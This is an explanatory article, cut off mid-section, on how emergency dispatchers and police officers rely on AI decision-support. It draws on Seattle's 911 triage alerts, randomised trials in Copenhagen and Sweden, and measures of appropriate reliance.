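# Training people to use AI advice: lessons from emergency dispatchers and police officers

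## Dispatchers, officers and machine advice

A decision-support system is software that recommends, ranks or warns while a person makes the final decision. The Seattle Fire Department uses one on its 911 medical calls. When someone calls about a relative's stomach pain, for example, the software analyses the caller's words while the dispatcher is still asking questions, and can show a pop-up alert that the call may suit the nurse line. The dispatcher can send an ambulance at once, or transfer the caller to nurses at a call centre in Texas and keep the ambulance free for someone else. Either choice can be wrong, and the dispatcher has to make it while the caller waits.

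Training people to use AI advice means teaching operators, the people who receive the advice and decide, when to follow it and when to overrule it. Software that detects more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do saves nobody if they dismiss its alerts. Even if the software is usually right, its errors do harm when dispatchers have stopped checking its advice. In randomised trials in Copenhagen and Sweden, working dispatchers received advice from software and decided whether to follow it.

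Seattle's callers learned of the alerts from The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls* (2026). The department had used the software, made by the Danish company Corti, for more than two years without telling callers or holding a public review. The live prompts began in December 2023, according to GeekWire, and the department's medical director credits them with a rise in calls sent to the nurse line. In KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026), Fire Chief Harold Scoggins confirmed that dispatchers make the final decision. He also acknowledged a gap in oversight, since the department does not track calls all the way through. The rise in referrals suggests that the alerts change what dispatchers do, but it does not show whether the right callers are being referred. In Tech Policy Lab's *TPL leaders weigh in on Seattle's AI use in 911 calls*, Franziska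 Roesner, a computer security researcher at the University of Washington, points out that without information on outcomes, outsiders cannot easily judge whether callers are better off. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* recounts that a city technology officer warned the department as early as 2019 that such software could carry racial and gender bias into life-or-death decisions.

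### What operators decide, and what the software gives them

An emergency dispatcher has little time to work out what is wrong, how urgent it is, which crew to send and what the caller should do until the crew arrives. Dispatchers take about 75 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest, and chest compressions start nearly three minutes into the call. John Ayers, an epidemiologist at the University of California San Diego, gives these figures in Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR*.

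Police make similar decisions. Control-room staff choose which incident gets the next free car, and officers choose where to patrol and whom to stop, often with partial information and in situations that change within seconds. Karanasios (2026), in *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, describes the instinct they use as fast pattern recognition built over years of real incidents. Police have hours or weeks for other decisions, such as judging how likely a suspect is to offend again or whether to let visiting football fans attend a match. The difference matters for training because an officer at a desk can check a machine's advice, while a dispatcher with a caller on the line usually can't.

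The advice reaches operators in several forms.

- Alerts interrupt the operator when the software detects something, as in Seattle. Silence then carries a message too, since an operator may read the absence of an alert as an all-clear.
- Rankings and scores put people or incidents in order. Avon and Somerset Police, in the west of England, use a product called Qlik Sense to monitor the likelihood that someone will reoffend.
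- Predicted locations mark the streets where the software expects crime.
- Generated text covers summaries, suggested questions and answers to an officer's queries. It can contain invented facts in fluent prose, which a score or a map pin cannot.

### How far the tools had spread by late 2026

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on 3 December that 42% of 911 centres in the United States were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure includes centres that were only evaluating a tool as well as those that depended on one daily, so it is an upper limit on actual use. The 740 emergency communications professionals who responded thought AI should begin with routine work: transcribing calls, translating, and taking non-emergency calls.

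An earlier survey shows more clearly how little of this is advice on decisions. *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* (Elichai, 2025) draws on answers from 1,379 staff of emergency centres. Among those who had adopted AI, one in four used it for live transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. Amir Elichai heads Carbyne, which sells software to such centres and ran the survey jointly with a 911 professional association, according to NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025). Because Carbyne has reasons to make adoption look widespread, the low figure for triage is more believable.

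Vendors are moving from transcribing calls towards guiding dispatchers during them. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, first adopted an assistant named Ava for non-emergency calls. Its maker, Aurelian, told KIRO 7 that Ava runs in about 15 states. The county is now piloting Cora, which shows dispatchers questions and reference notes on screen during emergency calls. People still answer every emergency call there, and Cora does not speak to the caller, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. APCO International, the dispatchers' professional body, announces in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* a partnership to build its own call protocols into a commercial assistant.

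In February, Security Today (2026) published a vendor's survey of American police and other first responders. Of the respondents, 51% used AI for administrative tasks and 49% used it for live video surveillance and facial recognition. Among law enforcement staff, 79% called human oversight essential. Karanasios describes control-room staff in England who use a tool called Untrite Thrive to help allocate resources. Karanasios also describes a crime-prediction prototype that the government announced in August 2025 and plans to deploy across the country by 2030.

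Armies disclose much less about how many soldiers see machine recommendations or how often soldiers follow them. The best-known system is Maven, which the US military uses to pick out possible targets in imagery and other data. NATO announced in 2025 that it had bought a version for its own command.

### Trust, reliance and the errors between them

*Trust* is what an operator believes or feels about a system's reliability, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is what the operator does with the advice, and it shows in decisions. An operator can have one without the other. A dispatcher may praise the software in a staff survey but dismiss most of its alerts, while a colleague who thinks little of it follows every alert because a supervisor counts the overrides. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people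 use AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice in the right cases.

*Over-reliance* means following wrong advice when one's own judgment would have been right. For example, a caller who is having a heart attack reports jaw pain and sweating, and the dispatcher is about to send an ambulance but transfers the call to a nurse line because an alert recommends it. *Under-reliance* means rejecting right advice when one's own judgment is wrong, as when a dispatcher assumes that someone who collapsed has only fainted and dismisses an alert that correctly warns of cardiac arrest.

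A common source of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. One example comes from West Midlands Police in England, which decided in 2025 to stop fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from attending a match in Birmingham. According to Karanasios, part of the force's case came from Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, which had described an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. Senior officers repeated the false information in safety meetings and in evidence to Members of Parliament, although checking the fixture list would have exposed the error. They did not face the time pressure that dispatchers do, so haste cannot be the whole explanation.

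*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. For example, an officer may have seen a year of figures showing that the burglary forecast was more accurate than the shift's own guesses, yet still drive to the usual streets. Rejecting a forecast is not always aversion, because the officer may know that the street marked on the map has been empty since the builders moved in.

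Operators who rely on a system can make two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when control-room staff send the only available car to an incident that the software has wrongly ranked first. An *omission error* is failing to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a dispatcher who is used to cardiac arrest alerts hears a caller describe odd gasping but sees no alert, and so does not ask whether the patient is breathing normally. Supervisors will find omission errors harder to trace because the log contains no alert to look up.

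### Why more trust is the wrong target

*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is better than one's own judgment and rejecting it when it is worse. In its simplest form, it corresponds to two of the four cells below.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

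A campaign to raise trust leads people to follow more of a tool's advice, both good and bad. In an invented example, a tool advises on 100 calls, each with two options, ambulance or nurse line, and is right on 80 of them. A dispatcher who follows 60% of the advice, without being able to tell good from bad, is right on 56 calls: 48 where they followed good advice and 8 where they overruled bad advice. If the same dispatcher is persuaded to follow 90%, the total rises to 74, but the number of wrong recommendations followed also rises, from 12 to 18. Even following all the advice would only bring the total to 80, the tool's own score. A dispatcher who can tell good advice from bad, following 72 of the 80 good recommendations and rejecting 15 of the 20 bad ones, is right on 87.

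The campaign does harm when the tool is poor. If the advice is right on only 40 calls in 100, raising compliance from 60% to 90% lowers the dispatcher's correct decisions from 48 to 42. Some errors are also worse than others. An unnecessary ambulance ties up a crew for an hour, while a heart attack patient sent to the nurse line may die, so a service could reasonably want its dispatchers to overrule a nurse-line alert more readily than a cardiac arrest alert.

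The table simplifies by counting every wrong recommendation followed as over-reliance, even where the dispatcher would have made the same mistake alone. Raees and Papangelis distinguish eight combinations, because the person's first judgment, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 to count only the four in which either the person or the machine started out right and the other wrong. When both start out right, a correct final decision may reflect only that overlap, and it does not show that the person can tell good advice from bad. Researchers have not settled on one method. Of the 22 experiments in the review, ten use the simple count and ten the stricter one. The stricter count is harder to use in practice because somebody has to record the dispatcher's own judgment before the alert appears.

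These ideas are older than the current software. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the two failures their first standard names: *misuse* for relying on automation too much, and *disuse* for neglecting it. They traced disuse largely to false alarms. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See argued that an operator's trust should match what the system can do, and should rise and fall with its performance from one situation to another. A dispatcher with well-matched trust might rely on the software when the caller speaks clearly and doubt it when the caller is whispering or the line is bad.

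Most of the experimental evidence since then comes from people who do neither job. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and many were recruited online. Unlike a lay person judging an unfamiliar task, a dispatcher with fifteen years of experience has a lot of expertise to compare with the machine's advice, and may trust that expertise too much.

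### When the machine gives the better instructions

A study in the July 2026 issue of *JAMA Internal Medicine* gives some reason to doubt, at least for one task, that people are more capable than the machines they watch over, as discussions of human oversight tend to assume. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Instructor* (2026), Nimit Desai, John Ayers and colleagues tested how well AI systems can talk a bystander through CPR, the chest compressions that keep blood moving after the heart stops. They first tested general-purpose models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in simulated emergencies. The models averaged 90% on a checklist of essential steps, such as where to press and how fast, and 70% on a fuller list that includes letting the chest rise completely between compressions.

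The team then built ChatCPR, an AI agent based on dispatcher training materials, and revised it until it scored 100% on both lists. In the main test, they blindly compared ChatCPR's instructions with those that dispatchers had given callers in 12 recordings of real 911 calls. Dispatchers met 85% of the essential criteria, and ChatCPR met all of them. On the fuller list, dispatchers scored 63% and ChatCPR 99%, according to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*. Ayers writes in Sensible Medicine that ChatCPR's only miss was asking about responsiveness and breathing in the wrong order on one call. Dispatchers most often fell short on checking whether the patient was awake, explaining how deep and fast to press, and sending someone for a defibrillator.

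The comparison somewhat favours the software, because its developers had tuned it to this kind of checklist, while the dispatchers were handling live calls amid other work. The scores also count instructions given and don't measure survival, since no bystander in the study gave chest compressions at ChatCPR's direction. Still, 36 percentage points is a wide gap even for 12 calls, and a line of text on a screen could supply several of the missed steps.

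If the gap holds up in live use, under-reliance becomes the main danger for this task, because a dispatcher who overrules a nearly faultless script on instinct will usually make the instructions worse. Whether this is also true of Seattle's nurse-line alerts is unclear, because their outcomes are still unknown. A dispatcher could therefore have both tools on one screen and need to defer to ChatCPR but question the alerts. Ayers suggests that ChatCPR might give dispatchers standard guidance while they coach the caller. No dispatcher used it that way in the study, so it is not known how many would read its words to a frightened caller instead of using their own.

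## Measuring what dispatchers do with the advice

Researchers can find out what dispatchers do with a machine's advice by showing it on some calls, hiding it on others and comparing the decisions. Very few have done so. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for research published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found two randomised trials. In Copenhagen, dispatchers recognised hardly more cardiac arrests when they saw alerts than when they didn't. In Sweden, dispatchers who saw a ranking of waiting patients made somewhat better choices, and would probably have done even better if they had followed it more often.

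### Alerts for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's ambulance service answers about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in call handling. *To explain or not to explain?* points out that a patient whose heart has stopped cannot make the call, so the dispatcher has to rely on what a bystander notices.

From September 2018 to December 2019, these dispatchers worked with a machine learning model trained on recordings of earlier calls. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second during each call. If the probability passed a set threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers were free to ignore the alert, but if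 they followed it, they had to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

Blomberg and colleagues randomised calls rather than dispatchers. Whenever the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert, so the same dispatcher might get an alert on one call and none on the next. The computer also logged the times of the hidden alerts.

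The trial randomised 5,242 calls. Blomberg and colleagues removed every call that turned out not to be a cardiac arrest and some others, such as those in which CPR had begun before the call. That left 654 confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when the alert appeared and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when it stayed hidden. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the alerts had no effect, was 0.15, so chance could easily account for the difference. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers started CPR instructions on 64.8% of the calls with an alert and 61.9% of those without, a difference chance could also explain.

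The timing suggests that dispatchers mostly worked as they would have without the alerts. On average, they recognised a cardiac arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared. When the alert was hidden, they recognised it 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. Acting immediately on every alert would have saved those 20 seconds and caught the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert.

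The alerts may still have helped. The counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points in recognition to a gain of about 7. There was also little room for improvement, because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial around a gain of 10 points, which was the gap between the model and the dispatchers in an earlier study.

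That 90.5% is surprisingly high, since dispatchers recognised only 77.5% of arrests across all the calls the software processed. This is probably because the trial included only arrests that the model had detected, which would also tend to be easier for dispatchers to recognise. For example, a caller who says that a man has turned blue and isn't breathing gives the dispatcher and the software the same clue.

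Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to poor compliance and concede that "in hindsight" they should have given dispatchers more education. More education might have helped, but the trial can't show whether it would have, because it had no better-trained group for comparison. The researchers also point out that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts. If dispatchers had learned which phrases to listen for, they would also have done better on calls without an alert, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

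The 654 calls were all real arrests that the model had detected, so they can't show how often dispatchers sent a full response because of a false alert (a commission error) or overlooked an arrest because there was no alert (an omission error). The model missed 15% of arrests, and on those calls the dispatcher heard a bystander describe an arrest while no alert appeared. If the lack of an alert reassured some dispatchers, the main comparison would not have detected it. Overloaded servers also left a quarter of all calls unanalysed, so the lack of an alert did not necessarily mean that the software had found nothing alarming.

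A 2023 analysis by Blomberg's group, which Lee and colleagues summarise, linked the arrests that such software misses to misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing and language barriers. Dispatchers probably find those calls hard too, so a dispatcher who waits for an alert gets none when help would be most useful.

### Was it a mistake to ignore the alerts?

*Alert precision* is the share of a system's alerts that are true. In Copenhagen it was 17.8%, so more than four in five alerts were false. In the 2023 analysis, it was 17.1%.

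Precision was this low largely because cardiac arrests are rare. Out of 100,000 calls in Copenhagen, about 660 concerned an arrest, and the model detected 85% of them, or about 560. It wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the other calls, but there were more than 99,000 of those, so it produced about 2,580 false alerts. Only about 560 of its 3,140 alerts were therefore correct. Dispatchers detected fewer arrests, but they were right 55.8% of the time when they suspected one, so the software's alerts must have seemed unreliable to them.

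A false alert does not always lead to an unnecessary ambulance. Of the 4,283 false alerts in the trial, whether shown to dispatchers or hidden from them, 2,764 were for calls that got the full cardiac arrest response anyway, perhaps because the patient was gravely ill for another reason. The other 1,519 got a lesser response. If dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised.

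When a dispatcher disagreed with an alert, the alert was less likely to be correct than the overall precision suggests, because many true alerts only confirmed what the dispatcher already thought. An alert could make a difference only when the dispatcher would otherwise have missed a cardiac arrest or sent less than the full response. There were roughly 1,573 such alerts, and 54 of them (3.4%) were for real arrests. The percentage is approximate because the 54 come only from the calls that remained after the exclusions. Still, dispatchers who disagreed with the software were right about the patient nearly every time.

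But the dispatcher who is right most often may not make the best decisions when one kind of error is far worse than the other. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) judge reliance by how good the resulting decisions are, rather than by how often people accept the advice. By that standard, heeding every alert makes sense if recognising one more arrest matters more than avoiding 28 unnecessary full responses.

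Whether the extra responses are worthwhile may depend on whether the service has spare crews or already has patients waiting. In Copenhagen, they would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. That is about three more a day over the 16-month trial, on top of about 116. Dispatchers would have recognised one more cardiac arrest roughly every nine days. Each full response also takes up a physician-staffed vehicle, which is likely to be scarcer than an ambulance.

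The benefit is harder to estimate. Dispatchers gave CPR instructions in about 70% of the arrests they recognised, so 54 more recognised arrests might have led to about 37 more callers getting instructions. Blomberg and colleagues did not compare survival.

So the dispatchers had good reason to doubt any single alert, even if the service as a whole may have done worse as a result. It would be unfair to call this algorithm aversion, because although the model detected a larger share of cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, its alerts were right much less often than their own suspicions. The protocol also left out a quicker response, which is to ask once more whether the patient is breathing normally. This takes a few seconds and doesn't commit an ambulance. The service could also change the threshold for showing an alert, which would trade missed cardiac arrests against false alarms.

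### A ranking on request in Sweden

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, asked dispatchers to decide who should get the next ambulance when several people were waiting. Their trial, MADLAD, ran in the Uppsala region from February 2021 to December 2024, and Västmanland joined for the last six months. A nurse had already judged that each patient needed an ambulance, but not lights and sirens.

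When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. The software calculated a risk score for each patient and randomly assigned the situation to one of two groups. In one group, the screen marked the patient with the highest score. In the other, the scores stayed hidden. In both groups, the dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls, and sent the ambulance.

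The model calculated the score from the patient's age and other basic details, the nurse's answers to a structured questionnaire, and the free-text notes on the call. The score combined the predicted chances of several outcomes, such as urgent transport to hospital and death within 30 days. Spangler and colleagues checked the dispatchers' choices against the National Early Warning Score, which was not one of the model's own targets and rates how ill a patient is from vital signs such as pulse and temperature. Ambulance crews measured these on arrival without knowing whether the dispatcher had seen the ranking. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest early warning score, and ties counted as correct.

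Across 1,245 situations, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the ranking and 62.5% without it. The ranking raised the odds of a correct choice by 28% (odds ratio 1.28, p = 0.047), with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00, meaning no effect, to 1.63. This finding is fragile because Spangler and colleagues had to estimate some missing vital signs using random draws, and they warn that the choice of random seed can determine whether the result is statistically significant. They had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis.

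The task was also very hard. Picking a patient at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so dispatchers and nurses working without the ranking beat chance by less than 7 percentage points.

#### How far dispatchers followed the ranking

With the ranking on screen, dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient it favoured in 80.9% of situations. This figure overstates how much they relied on the ranking, because dispatchers who could not see it chose the same patient in 54.0% of situations. The ranking therefore changed about 27 choices in 100, and in most of the rest dispatchers would have chosen the favoured patient without it.

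Spangler and colleagues estimate that dispatchers would have been right in 72.2% of situations if they had always followed the ranking, 9.7 percentage points more than they managed without it. Their actual improvement was 5.8 points, about 60% of that potential gain. Dispatchers overruled the ranking about 126 times in the 660 situations where they could see it. If they had followed it those times too, they would have made about 26 more correct choices on balance.

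Dispatchers' agreement with the ranking rose by 26.9 points out of a possible 46, from 54.0% to 80.9%. They therefore accepted 58% of the advice that differed from their own likely choice, and they gained 60% of the possible improvement. Those two shares would be roughly equal if dispatchers accepted the ranking without regard to whether it was right. If they had been good at spotting the model's errors, they would have gained a larger share of the improvement than the share of advice they accepted. The results show no sign that dispatchers could tell good advice from bad, but the figures are uncertain enough that the match could be a coincidence.

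#### The confidence marker

The ranking came with a marking that was red when the model was confident and orange when it was less so. The marked patient was the sickest in 78.5% of red situations and 67.4% of orange ones, so the colour was a useful hint about when to follow the ranking. Yet dispatchers followed the two colours almost equally often, at 81.7% for red and 80.3% for orange.

The missing improvement was mostly due to dispatchers overruling the software when it was confident. Spangler and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had followed every red marking and kept to their actual choices on the orange ones, they would have been right in 71.8% of situations, almost as many as with full compliance. Overruling the software lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points, 3.5 of which came from situations in which it was confident. Overruling it on the orange markings made almost no difference.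 The trial does not show whether dispatchers overlooked the colours, misunderstood them, or saw them and disagreed.

#### Use over four years

Spangler and colleagues found no clear change in compliance over time, though they had expected that it might rise as dispatchers got used to the tool or fall as they lost faith in it. The odds of following the ranking fell by about 2% a month, which could be chance (p = 0.07), but a real decline at that pace would reduce the odds by about a fifth each year. Choices in the group without the ranking did not improve either. Seeing the tool's picks for years apparently did not teach dispatchers to spot the sicker patient themselves, so experience with a tool does not replace training.

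Some dispatchers seem to have got around the randomisation to see the ranking. Spangler and colleagues excluded 350 comparisons, nearly all because the dispatcher had run another one with some of the same patients before any ambulance left. Of these, 200 were first assigned to the group without the ranking, more than an even split would normally produce (p = 0.01). The software kept an exact repeat in the same group, but adding another patient to the list could trigger a new random assignment. The groups were also unequal before exclusions, with 969 situations assigned to the ranking and 876 to the comparison group. Spangler and colleagues consider serious bias unlikely because the patients in the two groups were similar.

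If that reading is right, dispatchers who overruled the ranking in about a fifth of situations also made an extra effort to see it. A survey would probably have recorded them as keen users. They also decided faster with the ranking, taking a median of 96 seconds from comparison to dispatch, against 202 without it. The ranking may have settled discussions that would otherwise have dragged on, or cut short ones that were worth having.

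### Measuring the right kind of reliance

Agreement rates show how much advice people follow, but not whether they follow the right advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two by asking for a decision twice. The operator makes a first judgment, sees the advice and then makes a final decision. Leaving out the cases in which the first judgment and the advice agree gives two measures, in which each line of a fraction is a number of cases:

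$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{first judgment wrong, advice right, final decision right}}{\text{first judgment wrong, advice right}}$$

$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{first judgment right, advice wrong, final decision right}}{\text{first judgment right, advice wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance measures how often operators switch to the advice when it would correct their mistake. Relative self-reliance measures how often they keep their own correct decision when the advice is wrong. The shortfall from 100% is under-reliance on the first measure and over-reliance on the second. An operator who always follows the advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse.

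Suppose a service tests its dispatchers on 200 cases, each with two possible answers. The dispatcher's first judgment and the advice differ in 80 cases, and the advice is right in 60 of those and the first judgment in 20. They agree in the other 120 cases and are both right in 100 of those. The table compares results before any training, after a course that teaches dispatchers when to follow the advice, and after a campaign that only urges them to follow it.

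| | Before | After the course | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (of 60) | 24 | 42 | 42 |
| Holds firm against wrong advice (of 20) | 15 | 14 | 6 |
| Right final decisions (of 200) | 139 | 156 | 148 |

After the course, relative AI reliance rises from 40% to 70%, while relative self-reliance falls from 75% to 70%. Dispatchers gain 18 correct decisions and lose one, so accuracy rises by 8.5 points, from 69.5% to 78%. The campaign also raises accuracy, by 4.5 points, but after it dispatchers resist only 30% of the wrong advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn against judging by accuracy alone, which would hide this loss.

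The example also shows why a test needs many cases. Relative self-reliance here depends on 20 cases, so one decision moves it by 5 percentage points, and the drop from 15 to 14 could easily be chance. Better software gives wrong advice less often, so a service that uses it has to collect more cases to find enough wrong advice for a test.

Real scores can be far from ideal. Schemmer and colleagues had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model. Those who saw the advice without an explanation switched to right advice only 29.6% of the time and kept their own answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time. The reviews were deliberately chosen so that the model was wrong on half of them, so the participants' caution made some sense. Even so, their accuracy went from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted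 Decision Making* (2024) applies the same two measures to people judging reviews.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with the advice does better than either the person or the software would do alone. The dispatchers in the example fall short of this standard even after the course, since they are right on 156 cases and the software alone would be right on 160. A research team asking whether people add anything to a machine needs this standard. For a service whose dispatchers will make the final decision in any case, the rise from 139 to 156 matters more.

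### The missing first judgment

Neither trial can report these measures, because neither recorded what the dispatcher thought before the advice appeared. In Copenhagen, the alert appeared during the call, while the dispatcher was still forming a view. If the dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest ten seconds later, nobody can tell whether the alert helped. In Sweden, dispatchers did not register a choice before they pressed the button, and they discussed the patients with the nurses afterwards.

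The comparison groups fill part of the gap by showing that dispatchers without the ranking chose correctly in 62.5% of situations, but they don't show which situations those were. A dispatcher who followed the ranking may have corrected a mistake, made a new one or kept the original choice, and the group averages don't separate these cases.

Schoeffer and colleagues offer a partial way around the problem. For decisions between two options, they can work out how often an operator follows or overrules right and wrong advice from three numbers: how often the advice is right, how often the operator follows it and how often the final decision is right. Suppose the advice is right on 80 of 100 calls, the dispatcher follows it on 70 and the final decision is right on 74. The dispatcher must then have followed right advice 62 times and wrong advice 8 times, and overruled right advice 18 times and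 wrong advice 12 times. Someone who followed 70% of the advice at random would be right on only about 62 calls, so this dispatcher can tell good advice from bad better than chance. The method doesn't show what the dispatcher would have done without the advice.

How often operators follow the advice is sometimes enough to reveal a problem. If the advice is right 90% of the time, an operator who follows less than 80% of it will do worse than the software. Even if they reject all the wrong advice, they also reject correct advice in more than 10% of cases, which is more often than the software is wrong.

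This method doesn't work on the published Swedish figures, because ties count as correct whichever patient the dispatcher picks, and some situations involved more than two patients. It doesn't work on the Copenhagen recognition rates either, because they leave out the false alerts.

The obvious remedy is to ask people for a judgment before they see the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did. A volunteer at a computer can answer twice without harm, but on a cardiac arrest call, entering a first judgment would take time that the dispatcher could use to get chest compressions started. Asking for a first judgment can also distort the result, as Schoeffer and colleagues note, because people may stick to an answer once they have given it.

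In the Swedish setting, recording a dispatcher's first judgment would add very little delay. The dispatcher could mark a preferred patient in a second or two before asking for the ranking, and half of the patients in the trial waited 45 minutes or more for an ambulance. For cardiac arrests, it is safer to record first judgments in a practice session with seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers mixed in with ordinary or practice ones.

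### Why dispatchers may have followed the advice more in Sweden

The two tools gave very different kinds of advice.

| | Copenhagen | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| How the advice arrived | An alert appeared during the call | The dispatcher pressed a button |
| What the dispatcher decided | Whether to treat the call as a cardiac arrest | Which waiting patient got the next ambulance |
| How often the advice was wrong | 82% of alerts | 28% of rankings |
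| Correct without the advice | 90.5% of detected arrests | 62.5% of situations |
| Correct with the advice | 93.1% of detected arrests | 68.3% of situations |
| Correct if dispatchers always followed it | 100% of detected arrests | 72.2% of situations |

The difference between the Copenhagen and Swedish results could be due to chance. Dispatchers in Copenhagen gained 2.6 of a possible 9.5 points, or 27%, compared with 60% in Sweden. But the Copenhagen counts are also compatible with a gain of up to about 7 points, which would be a larger share than in Sweden, and the Swedish gain could be close to zero.

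If the difference is real, false alarms are an obvious possible explanation. Copenhagen's dispatchers learned from experience that most alerts were false, whereas the Swedish ranking was right more often than not. The way the advice arrived may matter too. A dispatcher who presses a button has paused to compare patients and is ready for an answer. An alert during a call arrives while the dispatcher is listening to the caller, and dispatchers may discount it if it contradicts what they have just heard, as experts often do with contrary advice.

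Following the advice also took more resources in Copenhagen, where heeding an alert committed an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle that the dispatcher would otherwise have kept free. In Sweden the ambulance was going to somebody anyway, so following the ranking used no extra resources. The stakes were also lower in Sweden, because a nurse had already assessed the patients and none seemed to need lights and sirens. A wrong choice there usually meant a longer wait, whereas a patient could die if a Copenhagen dispatcher missed a cardiac arrest. High stakes could lead dispatchers to send help just in case, or to trust only what they heard on the call themselves.

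*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that the Copenhagen tool gave no reasons for its predictions. The Swedish dispatchers, by contrast, could click on a marking to see more about the risk assessment.

No study has isolated which of these differences mattered. To find out, a service would have to change one feature at a time, for example by showing the same cardiac arrest warning automatically on some calls and only on request on others. Neither trial compared dispatchers with more and less training, so whether education would improve compliance remains untested in live dispatch.

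The rest of the research on AI in dispatch cannot fill this gap. Lee and colleagues found 18 studies. Eleven built models from past records, but none tested its model on independent data from elsewhere. Three used simulated calls or scenarios. Apart from the trials, the other two looked back at how cardiac arrest software had performed in real use. In one of those, by Byrsell and colleagues, the software recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds and dispatchers after 94. The Copenhagen trial is a reason not to assume that this 22-second difference would lead to earlier CPR. Models do not always outperform dispatchers, either. One by Chin and colleagues was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for dispatchers.

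Lee and colleagues judged the Swedish trial to be at high risk of bias and had some concerns about bias in the Copenhagen one. Their search left out conference papers and preprints, where computer scientists publish much of their work, so it may have missed some experiments. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) is not among their 18 studies, but it adds no trial evidence. It evaluated a model for recognising strokes in Norway retrospectively, on calls that dispatchers had already handled without the model.

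## Finding out why operators follow or reject advice

The Swedish dispatchers overruled the ranking in about a fifth of situations, and the trial's data don't show why. One dispatcher may have known something about the patient that was missing from the software's data, and would need no correction. Another may have remembered a poor recommendation from the week before, and would need to learn how often the software is right. A third may have trusted their own judgment too much, and would need to learn how often they are right themselves.

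### Dutch police and advice that fits

*Confirmation bias* is people's tendency to accept information that fits what they already think and discount information that does not. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested for it in a 2021 online experiment with 124 Dutch police officers, published in 2023 as *Just like I thought*. The officers each read up to three short scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and gave 294 responses in total. In each, the suspects were fleeing and the officer had to choose one of two places to intercept them. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

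Selten and colleagues interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place most would choose. For instance, cash machine robbers usually escape in fast cars by the motorway, so most officers would expect to wait near the motorway entrance. The experiment randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected place or the other one, and whether it added a one-sentence explanation. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

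| Average trust in the recommendation | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice contradicts professional judgment** | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| **Advice fits professional judgment** | 5.26 | 5.25 |

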